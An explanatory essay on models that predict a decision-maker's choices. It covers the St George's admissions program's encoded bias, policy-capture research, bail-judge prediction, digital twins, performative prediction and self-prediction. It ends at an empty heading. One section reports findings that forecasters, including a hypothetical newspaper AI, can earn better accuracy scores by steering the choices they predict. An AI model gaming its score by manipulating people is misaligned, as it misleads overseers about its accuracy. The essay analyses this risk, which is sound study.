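# When a Model's Forecast of a Decision-Maker's Choice Becomes the Choice

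## Predicting a decision and making one

A choice model is a computer model, fit to a person's past decisions, that predicts what that person would decide in a new case. A bank can build one from a loan officer's approvals and refusals, a hospital from a doctor's referrals, and a court system from a judge's bail rulings. Anyone can check the prediction by waiting to see what the person decides.

A problem arises when the decision-maker reads the prediction before deciding. If a loan officer reads that she would probably refuse an application, and then refuses it, she has made the prediction come true, and it is hard to tell whether she decided anything. If the bank then uses her refusal to build its next model, the prediction also becomes evidence about her views. A London medical school had a version of this problem more than forty years ago, with a much simpler program than those in use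 today.

### The St George's program

St George's Hospital Medical School had 150 places a year and at least 2,000 applicants. Staff rejected about three-quarters on the written form alone. Roughly 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so staff decided most applications by reading the forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, thought a computer could do this reading. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* says he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants, then wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

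*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its scores showed a 90-95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. IEEE Spectrum reports that the computer and the assessors both graded the 1979 applicants and agreed in 90 to 95 percent of cases. One of these accounts is probably imprecise, because correlation and agreement are different statistics. Two markers' grades can correlate perfectly even if one marker is harsher throughout. The school took the match as grounds for replacing the panel.

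In late 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was putting application forms through the program. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to score one applicant under two descriptions, on a scale where higher scores were worse. The applicant scored 19 as "male/Caucasian", which meant an interview, and 37 as "female/non Caucasian", which meant rejection. Franglen happened to come in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, he answered, "It used to be worse." The 18-point gap between the two scores fits the penalties IEEE Spectrum reports, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

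Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

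Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". It therefore met the standard Franglen had set himself. Sixty applicants in 2,000 is 3%, and a test of agreement between the computer and the panel cannot detect a prejudice they share. If Franglen had removed the penalties, his program would presumably have matched the panel less well and seemed worse.

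Evans complained within the school in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Other staff reviewed the program and noticed that names and birthplaces affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Basing the rules on past admissions was a good way to predict what an admissions panel would do, but it was no defence of using them to choose medical students, and nobody involved seems to have made that distinction.

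The change in 1982 was also larger than "merely reflecting" suggests. A panel can argue, take on new members and become ashamed of a habit. Once the computer did all the initial selection, no panel graded the forms, and the scores were predictions of decisions that nobody was making. If the assessors' views had softened in 1983, the scores would have stayed the same until somebody rewrote the rules. That was unlikely to happen soon, since many of the staff didn't know what the program contained.

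Franglen wrote his rules by hand, whereas a modern choice model uses weights estimated from thousands of records. The difference hardly matters here, because both are designed to match the person's decisions.

### Choices, outcomes and considered judgements

The school could instead have fitted a program to predict which applicants would go on to pass their exams. Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their empty places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Younge offers this as the reason the school never noticed a problem, since candidates who got the grades came in through clearing and the student body looked reasonably mixed. The figures also hint that a score built to predict grades would have ranked applicants differently from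 one built to predict the panel's decisions. This evidence is limited because it covers only people who got in, and some of them may have had their earlier rejections from other schools.

The school could instead have had its most experienced assessors spend a week arguing over a sample of forms, then fitted a program to the verdicts they were willing to defend publicly.

A system can predict any of three targets: what the decision-maker would choose, what will happen, or what experts would judge best after reflection. A choice model predicts the first. An outcome model predicts an event, such as default, rearrest or disease, regardless of what anyone would decide about it.

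The answers can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a self-employed plumber with two years of accounts asks a bank for £20,000 to buy a van.

- **What the loan officer would choose.** She has refused 80 of the last 100 applicants with less than three years of accounts. The choice model gives an 80% probability that she will refuse.
- **What will happen.** The outcome model, which the bank has fitted to repayment records, gives a 6% probability of default. Suppose the bank earns £1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £12,000 on a default. On average it then makes 0.94 × £1,500 − 0.06 × £12,000 = £690 on loans like this one. Lending pays at any default probability below 1,500/13,500, or about 11%. On these figures the bank should lend.
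- **What experts would judge best.** Three senior underwriters spend an afternoon on the file. They notice that the plumber's work is seasonal and that repayments on £20,000 would leave nothing over in January. They would lend £14,000, enough for a used van.

The three models lead to three different decisions, which are to refuse the loan, to make it, and to lend less. Nobody has made a statistical error, and each model could be as accurate as one likes about its own target. Turning the 6% into a decision to lend required figures for two sums of money and the assumption that only the bank's profit counts. The underwriters dropped that assumption when they started to worry about how the plumber would manage in January.

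Some real systems predict both outcomes and decisions. American courts use risk scores that are supposed to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data are mostly arrests, as MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly fair algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* points out. Arrests depend on which neighbourhoods the police patrol and whom they stop, so a model that predicts rearrest is partly predicting police officers' choices.

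The experts' considered verdict is also a choice that people make, though under better conditions. A model that developers fit to such verdicts therefore still predicts what people would decide, and better conditions don't guarantee a good decision. According to Collier, a senior committee at St George's reviewed the school's program, including its penalties, before the school formally adopted it, and saw nothing wrong.

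### What makes a forecast wrong, and what makes a recommendation wrong

A forecast of an event or of someone's choice fails if it doesn't come true, whereas a recommendation about what someone ought to choose fails if the reasons for it are bad.

If the choice model predicts that the officer will refuse the plumber, and the officer, who has not seen the prediction, lends, the model was wrong about the officer. One loan does not refute a forecast that gave refusal an 80% chance, however. Testing that forecast takes many such cases, to see whether she refuses in about 80 of every 100. A consultant who recommends refusal is wrong about what to do if lending was the better course given everything the bank knows and cares about, whether or not the officer takes the advice. A recommendation to lend can be sound even if this plumber turns out to be one of the six in a hundred who default.

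The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe examined a related distinction, between predicting one's own action and intending it. In an example from *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957), a doctor tells a patient, in a nurse's presence, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. With one sentence in the future tense, the doctor informs the patient, expresses a decision about what is to happen, and gives the nurse an order. The sentence's grammar does not distinguish these uses. Anscombe therefore uses "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. On this account, an expression of intention differs from an estimate in the kind of justification the speaker could give.

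Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates the difference between predicting and intending with a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If he is asked why and answers that he has failed every other exam in the class, he is giving evidence, and his statement was a prediction. If he answers that he wants to annoy his parents, he is giving a reason for failing, so his statement expressed an intention. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because he might also answer that he always does what he wants. That looks like evidence, but Speaks notes that it only works as evidence if the student already intends to fail.

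The word "Refuse" on a loan officer's screen is ambiguous in the same way, and the same question, "Why refuse?", helps to resolve it. If the word comes from a choice model, it is based on this officer having turned down 80 of the last 100 applicants like this one. That is strong evidence that she will refuse. It might also be a weak reason to refuse, since perhaps she was right all 80 times, and there is some case for treating similar applicants alike. But somebody has to argue for that separately, because a model can predict decisions very accurately, as St George's model of its panel did, without those decisions being right.

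Another of Anscombe's examples applies when a forecast becomes a decision. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both include butter and the basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it, whereas the shopper has bought the wrong thing and would be foolish to fix that by crossing out "butter".

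A choice model's output starts out like the detective's list. If the officer decides differently, the output was wrong. Once her employer treats the output as what she should do, it works like the shopper's list, and a departure looks like her mistake, even if the output itself hasn't changed. The comparison fails in one important way, because the shopper wrote his list based on what he wanted, and nobody wrote the model's output for that reason.

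### How a forecast becomes a decision

A forecast of a person's decision can only be tested against an unassisted decision, one the person makes before seeing the model's output or without ever seeing it. The panel's 1979 gradings were apparently unassisted. An override is a final decision that differs from the model's output. A low number of overrides does not prove that the officer is deferring to the model, since she may have reached the same view on her own.

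Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available evidence. An officer who leaves the plumber's bank statements unopened because the screen displays "refuse", or because no warning has appeared, shows automation bias. An officer who reads the statements and then agrees with the model does not. The term refers to the failure to check, even when the person's decision is right, as it often will be by luck or because the model is good.

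In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" for a closely related case, in which someone adopts an AI system's output into a consequential decision with little independent verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than they would otherwise have given it. In their view, a human signature at the end of the process guarantees little, because under pressure of time or volume the AI can supply the framing, the options and the default, while the human merely approves the result. They are cautious about how common this is, since most of the studies they review measure willingness or self-reported use, and few have observed people relying on AI in decisions that matter. Older research on automation found people ignoring reliable machines as well as trusting unreliable ones.

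When a forecast does turn into a decision, and the decision into data, the process has four steps:

1. **Learn.** Developers fit a model to a person's past decisions. The result can be steadier than the person, because it does not reproduce her bad mornings.
2. **Show.** The person sees the model's output before deciding.
3. **Adopt.** The person makes the output her decision.
4. **Retrain.** Developers add that decision to the records and fit the model again, so that it now learns partly from its own earlier output.

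Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe the same feedback loop for the large language models behind today's chatbots, and explain why it is hard to correct. Developers can filter machine-written text out of their training data, but a decision that a person makes under a machine's influence is recorded as a human decision. The plumber's refusal would look like any other, and when the officer saw her next applicant with two years of accounts, her record would stand at 81 refusals out of 101.

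## How a model learns a person's decisions, and why it can do better than the person

A loan officer who adopts the output of a model of her own choices may make better decisions as well as save effort. Since the 1960s, psychologists have often found that a formula fit to an expert's judgements is more accurate than the expert. This is surprising because the analyst can build the formula without knowing which of those judgements were right. If the same holds for lending, the officer has a good reason to defer to the model.

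### Capturing a policy

Psychologists call the method policy capture, or judgmental bootstrapping. The analyst uses the expert's decisions to find a set of weights that would reproduce them, rather than asking her to explain her rules. Suppose the officer has rated 200 past applicants from 0 to 100.

1. The analyst turns each file into numbers, such as years of accounts and missed payments. These numbers are the cues.
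2. The analyst runs a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the officer's ratings. Whether the borrowers repaid plays no part in this.
3. The regression produces a formula, for example: rating = 35 + 6 × years of accounts − 10 × missed payments.
4. The analyst applies the formula to new applicants. The plumber has two years of accounts and no missed payments, so his predicted rating is 47. If the officer usually lends at 50 or above, the model predicts that she will refuse.

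Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, advises analysts to use more than 100 real cases and only a few cues. He also warns that experts may not know which cues they use. For example, an interviewer may believe she is judging job skills when the applicant's height, looks or accent is affecting her.

The formula can match the officer's ratings without describing how she thinks. She may never add anything up. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each judge they studied and found that small, readable formulas could capture most of the judges' behaviour.

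### Goldberg's test

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the classic comparison of experts with models of their judgment. In the data Goldberg used, 29 clinical psychologists had each judged 861 psychiatric patients. They saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fit a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the psychologist and the formula with the diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had already made.

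The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had a correlation of .31. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of 29 comparisons. When Goldberg built each model from about 86 patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons, so their advantage wasn't a result of testing them on the patients used to build them.

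The gain is small. Two evenly split yes-or-no classifications agree in 64 cases out of 100 if their correlation is .28, and in 65 or 66 if it is .31.

To explain the gain, Goldberg used an equation for the accuracy of a person's judgements:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the person's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgements and the truth.
- Re is how well the best linear formula, fit to the truth itself, can predict the truth from these cues.
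- Rs is how well a linear formula fit to the person can predict her judgements. It would be 1 if she always applied the same weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas. It is high if her weights lead to much the same ranking of cases as the best weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if her departures from her own formula tend to be in the right direction.

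A model of the person always applies the same weighted sum, so Rs becomes 1, the second half of the equation becomes zero, and the model's accuracy is G × Re.

For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was about .77 and C was .08. The first half of the equation gives .68 × .46 × .77 = .241 and the second half gives .08 × .89 × .64 = .045. The total is about .29, slightly different from the observed .28 because these inputs are averages over 29 people. The model's accuracy is .68 × .46 = .31. Switching to the model adds .072 to accuracy by removing inconsistency and subtracts .045 by discarding the psychologist's useful departures from her formula.

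A model can predict less accurately than the judgments it was built from. Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, and the averages correlated .35 with the diagnoses, whereas a model of those averages reached only .33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove, but it still discarded the psychologists' useful departures from its rule. The averaged ratings were also more accurate than the typical model of one psychologist. A bank might therefore gain more by averaging several officers' ratings than by modelling one officer, although it would have to pay several people to read every file.

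### How much of the expert is in the model?

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who worked with Goldberg, had explained these results by saying that a model extracts an expert's valid principles and leaves out her headaches and boredom. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he wrote, "I was wrong." He had tried 10,000 formulas with weights of random size, making sure only that each cue counted in the sensible direction, so that better test scores helped a student. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of the experts, and often better.

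Dawes called a formula "improper" if its weights are not chosen to best fit the outcome. Formulas with random weights, equal weights or weights copied from an expert are all improper. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares them across five studies. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, and the last column is for an outcome model tested on new cases.

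| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate students' later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
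| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The fourth row concerns graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of .48. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students, and all of them had been admitted. The data therefore can't show how well the committee screened out weak applicants.

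Random weights do well because moderate changes in the weights make little difference to the ranking. Suppose one formula counts grades twice as heavily as test scores and another does the reverse. Even if grades and test scores are uncorrelated, the two formulas' outputs correlate at .80. On this evidence, experts are most useful for choosing the cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

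This weakens one argument for deferring to a choice model. The officer might trust the model because it has learned her judgement, but a formula with equal weights, which takes only the choice of cues from her, might do better.

Dawes knew of only one published exception, and it was also in lending. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of them 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some very lopsided ratios, reanalysed the data, and found that 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

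*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models were more accurate than the people they modeled in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was .07. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −.07 to .10. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the studies raised the overall gain to .23. Replacing a person with a linear model of that person therefore seems to help on average, but the uncorrected evidence that it helps experts is weak.

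Goldberg proposed the method only for cases where nobody has good data on outcomes. When such data exist, an outcome model is usually better. In his study, the outcome model reached .46.

### The predicted judge

The strongest modern evidence for choice models comes from bail hearings, in which American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained one model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. They trained a second, a choice model they call the predicted judge, to predict whether judges would release the defendant, and gave it no data on what defendants did after release.

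They then sorted the judges into five groups, from the most to the least lenient. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each group saw similar defendants. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and failures to appear were 9.9% lower.

To test the predicted judge, the researchers took the defendants the most lenient group had released. They simulated jailing some of them, starting with those most likely to be jailed according to the model, until detention had risen by the same 6.6 points. Because these defendants had actually been released, the researchers knew who had missed court. Failures to appear fell by 13.4%, compared with 20.1% when they used the outcome model to choose whom to jail. They repeated the comparison for each stricter group.

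| Extra detention (percentage points) | Fall under the real judges | Fall under the predicted judge | Fall under the outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

Kleinberg and colleagues say the predicted judge achieves roughly half of the outcome model's gain. By these figures, it achieves between about a third and a half.

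This is a harder test for the model than Goldberg's. His psychologists and their models saw the same 11 scores, but the bail judges also saw the defendant in person. The judges still did worse than the model, which suggests that what they reacted to in the courtroom, or their own mood, misled them more often than it helped.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned from many judges at once, and a crowd's average is often better than one member's opinion. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models of seven judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. All seven models also did better than the real judges. However, the researchers compared each model with the groups of stricter judges, not with the judge it was built from, so the test doesn't directly show that each judge would have improved by following her own model.

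### What the model removes and what it keeps

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of similar cases, whereas bias is error in a consistent direction. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides noise into several kinds, according to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Level noise arises when some judges are harsher on average than others. Stable pattern noise arises when each judge weighs the features of a case in a consistent way that differs from other judges. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions from day to day.

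A model of a single judge removes only the occasion noise. It is as harsh as she is and gives each feature roughly the same weight. A model fit to many judges also averages out the differences between them, so the decision no longer depends on which judge is sitting that day. Neither model removes a bias that all the judges share. Franglen's program at St George's kept the prejudices of its panel in the same way.

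Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Suspiciousness had a correlation of .49 with their predictions but −.03 with actual assaults. A model of these psychiatrists would also treat suspiciousness as a warning sign, and would do so with perfect consistency.

Removing noise can make a bias more harmful. Suppose the loan officer rates applicants from one neighbourhood eight points too low, so that people who deserve a 55 get a 47. Suppose her mood then adds or subtracts up to 10 points at random, with every value equally likely, and she lends at 50 or above. She will lend to 35% of these applicants, because her mood sometimes raises the rating enough to offset the prejudice. She will lend to 75% of equally good applicants from elsewhere. A model of her removes the effect of mood but keeps the prejudice. If the bank applies the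 same cut-off to the model's ratings, it will lend to none of the first group and all of the second. The gap in approval rates grows from 40 percentage points to 100.

Armstrong makes a similar point about academic journals. Experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising new findings, so he suggests that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewers are unreliable.

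A model also can't use facts outside its data. If the bank's records have no field for seasonal work, no model built from them can account for the plumber's difficult January. The bail study shows that judges' use of such unrecorded information did more harm than good on average. Judges could still have noticed something important in some cases, while reacting to a defendant's manner in many more. Manchanda and colleagues suggest looking for the decisions that a judge's formula doesn't explain, since those may need individual attention.

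### How well current models predict individuals

Models can predict some people's professional decisions very well. *The Judge Variable* (2025) examines 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The researchers used language models to turn the written judgments into coded features, then trained ordinary statistical models to predict the rulings. The best models of single judges scored 92.85% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A model trained on many judges scored 82.63%, although it had 20 to 100 times as much data.

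The same result is troubling for the families. Single-judge models can have this advantage only if judges differ in consistent ways, so where a child lives may depend partly on which judge hears the case.

Language models that imitate people more generally have a weaker record. To make a "digital twin" of a person, developers give a model that person's answers to many questions and ask it to answer new ones as the person would. The largest public collection of data for this purpose, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), covers about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate. That is about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, implying that people did so about 82% of the time.

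A model can in principle predict a person better than her own earlier answers do, so a figure like 87.7% can be further from perfect than it looks. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person gives her usual answer nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions will match if both are usual or both are unusual, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that always gives her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, which is about 110% of her own consistency. Real surveys are more complicated, but the example shows that a score can exceed 100%. As in Goldberg's result, the model does better because it leaves out the person's random variation.

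Much of a twin's accuracy also comes from general patterns in human behavior. Wang and colleagues cite another project in which models given each person's interviews and surveys matched that person's answers 86% as consistently as the person did. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached 74%.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins captured differences between individuals. They used 12 behavioural experiments in which different groups of people saw different versions of a question. Within each group, they checked whether people whose twins gave above-average answers also gave above-average answers themselves. The median correlation was .028, close to zero. In one experiment, on how wording affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation for individuals was .003. The researchers also ran a test that should have been easier,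 on political attitudes, and gave the models each person's party. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of .222.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also reports that when models predicted personality scores from people's writing, their predictions often stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. A low average error was therefore poor evidence that a model had captured any particular person's personality.

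Some developers already let twins answer on people's behalf. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that completes surveys for paid online workers. The system accepted the twin's answer whenever the twin's confidence passed 75%, which happened for 51.1% of questions, and left the rest to the worker. Across all questions, the twins' predictions were off by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale.

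A fair test compares a choice model with the simplest forecast of the same person. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), researchers showed language models how particular people had rated some pairs of chatbot responses, then asked the models to predict those people's other ratings. The models did far better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that always predicted each person's most common rating. The loan officer refused 80 of her last 100 applicants with short accounts, so a program that always predicted "refuse" for them would have been 80% accurate. A choice model with 80% accuracy on the same applicants might be no better at identifying the 20 she approved.

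## What changes when people are shown a forecast of their own choice

A choice model may correctly predict 80% of a loan officer's unassisted decisions, then become much more or much less accurate once she starts reading its output. Predictions that change what they predict are usually called performative predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy.

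In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones, which influence events, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. They focused on prices, while Herbert Simon, writing the same year, focused on election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or the underdog.

Their question also applies to a single decision. Suppose someone tells the officer, "You will refuse this application with probability p." Let g(p) be the probability that she refuses after hearing this. The forecast is accurate if g(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of g.

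The three economists showed that at least one accurate forecast exists if g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes her chance of refusing jump. Her chance of refusing must be at least 0% when she hears "0%" and at most 100% when she hears "100%". So as p rises from 0 to 1, g(p) starts at or above p and ends at or below it, and without a jump the two must be equal somewhere.

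### Four reactions to the same forecast

Suppose that the officer, left alone, refuses 80% of applicants like the plumber. The table gives four ways she might react to a forecast.

| Reaction | g(p) | Forecasts that come true | Chance she refuses after hearing "80%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild influence | 0.8 + 0.3 × (p − 0.8) | 80% only | 80% |
| Follows the more likely option | 1 if p is above 0.5, 0 if below | 0% and 100% | 100% |
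| Contrarian | 0 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 1 | None | 0% |
| Full deference | p | All | 80% |

**Mild influence.** The officer moves 30% of the way from her usual habit towards whatever forecast she hears. If she hears "50%", she refuses 71% of the time, so that forecast is wrong. The only accurate forecast is "80%", which is also how often she refuses when she hears no forecast. This assumes that hearing an accurate forecast doesn't change her behavior. If hearing any forecast annoyed her into lending more often, one forecast would still be accurate, but it would be below 80%.

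This officer always chooses the option forecast as more likely. If she is told there is an 80% chance she will refuse, she always refuses, so a forecast that was exactly right when she didn't see it is now wrong by 20 percentage points. Either "You will certainly refuse" or "You will certainly lend" would come true if she were shown it. So would "50%", if she then tossed a coin. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one of the two certain forecasts to the other, but the plumber gets his van only if she is told she will lend.

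A forecast can also change what a group does. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Given how the paper assumes readers respond, the newspaper could announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, and any of the three would be accurate.

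The **contrarian** officer does the opposite of whatever she hears is more likely, so no announced forecast is accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a public health example in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. The result from 1954 doesn't help because the contrarian's behaviour jumps at 50%. If she reacted smoothly instead, with g(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be accurate but nearly useless.

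Under full deference, the officer always follows the forecast, so every forecast comes true, even one that is the opposite of what the officer would have chosen or a number that a program picked at random. Real people don't refuse exactly 37% of the time because a screen displays "37%", but many systems display only a word such as "Refuse", and anyone who always obeys it gives the system a perfect record.

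The first and last officers both refuse 80% of the time after hearing "80%". If the bank only announces that figure, it can't tell from its records which officer relies mostly on her own judgement and which follows whatever forecast she hears. Announcing a false forecast of "50%" would distinguish them, because the first would then refuse 71% of the time and the last 50%. Announced forecasts can therefore be very accurate even if the model has learned nothing about the person's judgement.

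### Rewarding accuracy can reward influence

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying forecasters under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. These rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

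With the mildly influenced officer, the forecaster does better by claiming a certainty he knows to be false, because the claim makes her more predictable. If he honestly announces 80%, she refuses 80% of the time and his average penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If he announces 100%, she refuses 86% of the time and his average penalty falls to 0.14 × 1² = 0.14.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes an honest report the only best report when forecasts have no influence) can fail in this way, even when there is exactly one accurate forecast to announce. For events with two possible outcomes, they found rules that keep the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects events. These rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three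 or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

Steering the officer doesn't improve an ordinary choice model's score while its developers fit it to a fixed set of past decisions, but it can if they start selecting or tuning models by how often the announced forecasts come true. The score can then rise because the model predicts the officer better or because its forecasts influence her choice, and the score alone doesn't show which.

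Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome of each possible action. A forecast such as "If you lend, the chance of default is 6%" may change whether a loan officer lends, but it shouldn't change whether the borrower repays. An accurate forecast of this kind always exists if the announcement affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. However, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may still gain by steering the officer towards whichever action has the more predictable result.

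This remedy works for an outcome model but not for a choice model, because the corresponding forecast of the officer's decision would be uninformative: "If you lend, the chance that you lend is 100%."

### Can people predict what they are still deciding?

Even if a forecast is accurate, it's not obvious what the officer should do with it while she is deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people have no use for probabilities about their own choices while they are deliberating. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

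Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose the officer prefers lending to refusing, both options are open to her, and someone offers her a bet that pays £100 if she lends. She should be willing to pay anything up to £100 for it, since she can lend and collect. If the price she would pay measures how likely she thinks the event is, she must be certain that she will lend. But if she is certain, refusing is no longer a serious possibility for her and she has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that a deliberating person shouldn't have betting probabilities for her own options, though he doesn't say that having them would be contradictory. She could attach some other number to each option, but it would play no part in her decision.

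Spohn noticed that the odds don't matter when someone bets on their own choice. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white by an amount worth £5 to her. She will order white to win a bet that leaves her £10 better off, whether she pays £1 for a prize of £11 or £1,000 for a prize of £1,010. Normally the first bet would suit even someone who thought white wine unlikely, and the second would suit only someone who was almost sure of it. Her willingness to take both therefore doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to order white.

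Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that these arguments confuse two choices. The officer may be willing to take the bet and lend as a package, but that doesn't mean she would take the bet on its own if she had any doubt about whether she would then lend. Levi answers that someone with such doubts is treating lending as something that may or may not happen to her, and so isn't deliberating about it. Rabinowicz also describes a milder version of the thesis, in which people can switch between predicting their action and choosing it but can't do both at once.

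In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects outright the thesis that you can't have probabilities for your own choices while you are deliberating. He quotes Spohn's remark that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have probabilities for things under one's own control, and answers, "I don't." Suppose you are torn between jobs at two universities, and one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. It seems natural to think you are now more likely to take that job, even though you haven't decided. The thesis also has awkward consequences for other events that depend on your choice. If your wife will worry if and only if you holiday in Iraq, the thesis implies that you can't have a probability for her worrying until you have chosen between Iraq and Italy.

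Hájek seems right that people can have these probabilities. James Joyce, a philosopher who also criticised Levi in 2002, thought that beliefs about one's own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling and help to explain how people come to act. But he agreed with Levi that they don't justify the act, which is the part of Levi's view that matters most for choice models. Evidence that the officer will refuse the plumber, such as the word "Refuse" on her screen, doesn't settle whether she should.

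In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran discusses a gambler, borrowed from Jean-Paul Sartre, who has resolved to stop. The gambler can look at his history and ask whether the resolution will last, as a friend might. But if that is all he does, he treats his decision as a fact to discover, even though it is up to him whether he gambles tonight. Moran doesn't think the gambler should ignore his history, because doing so might be a form of self-deception.

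### The judge who looks up her own ruling

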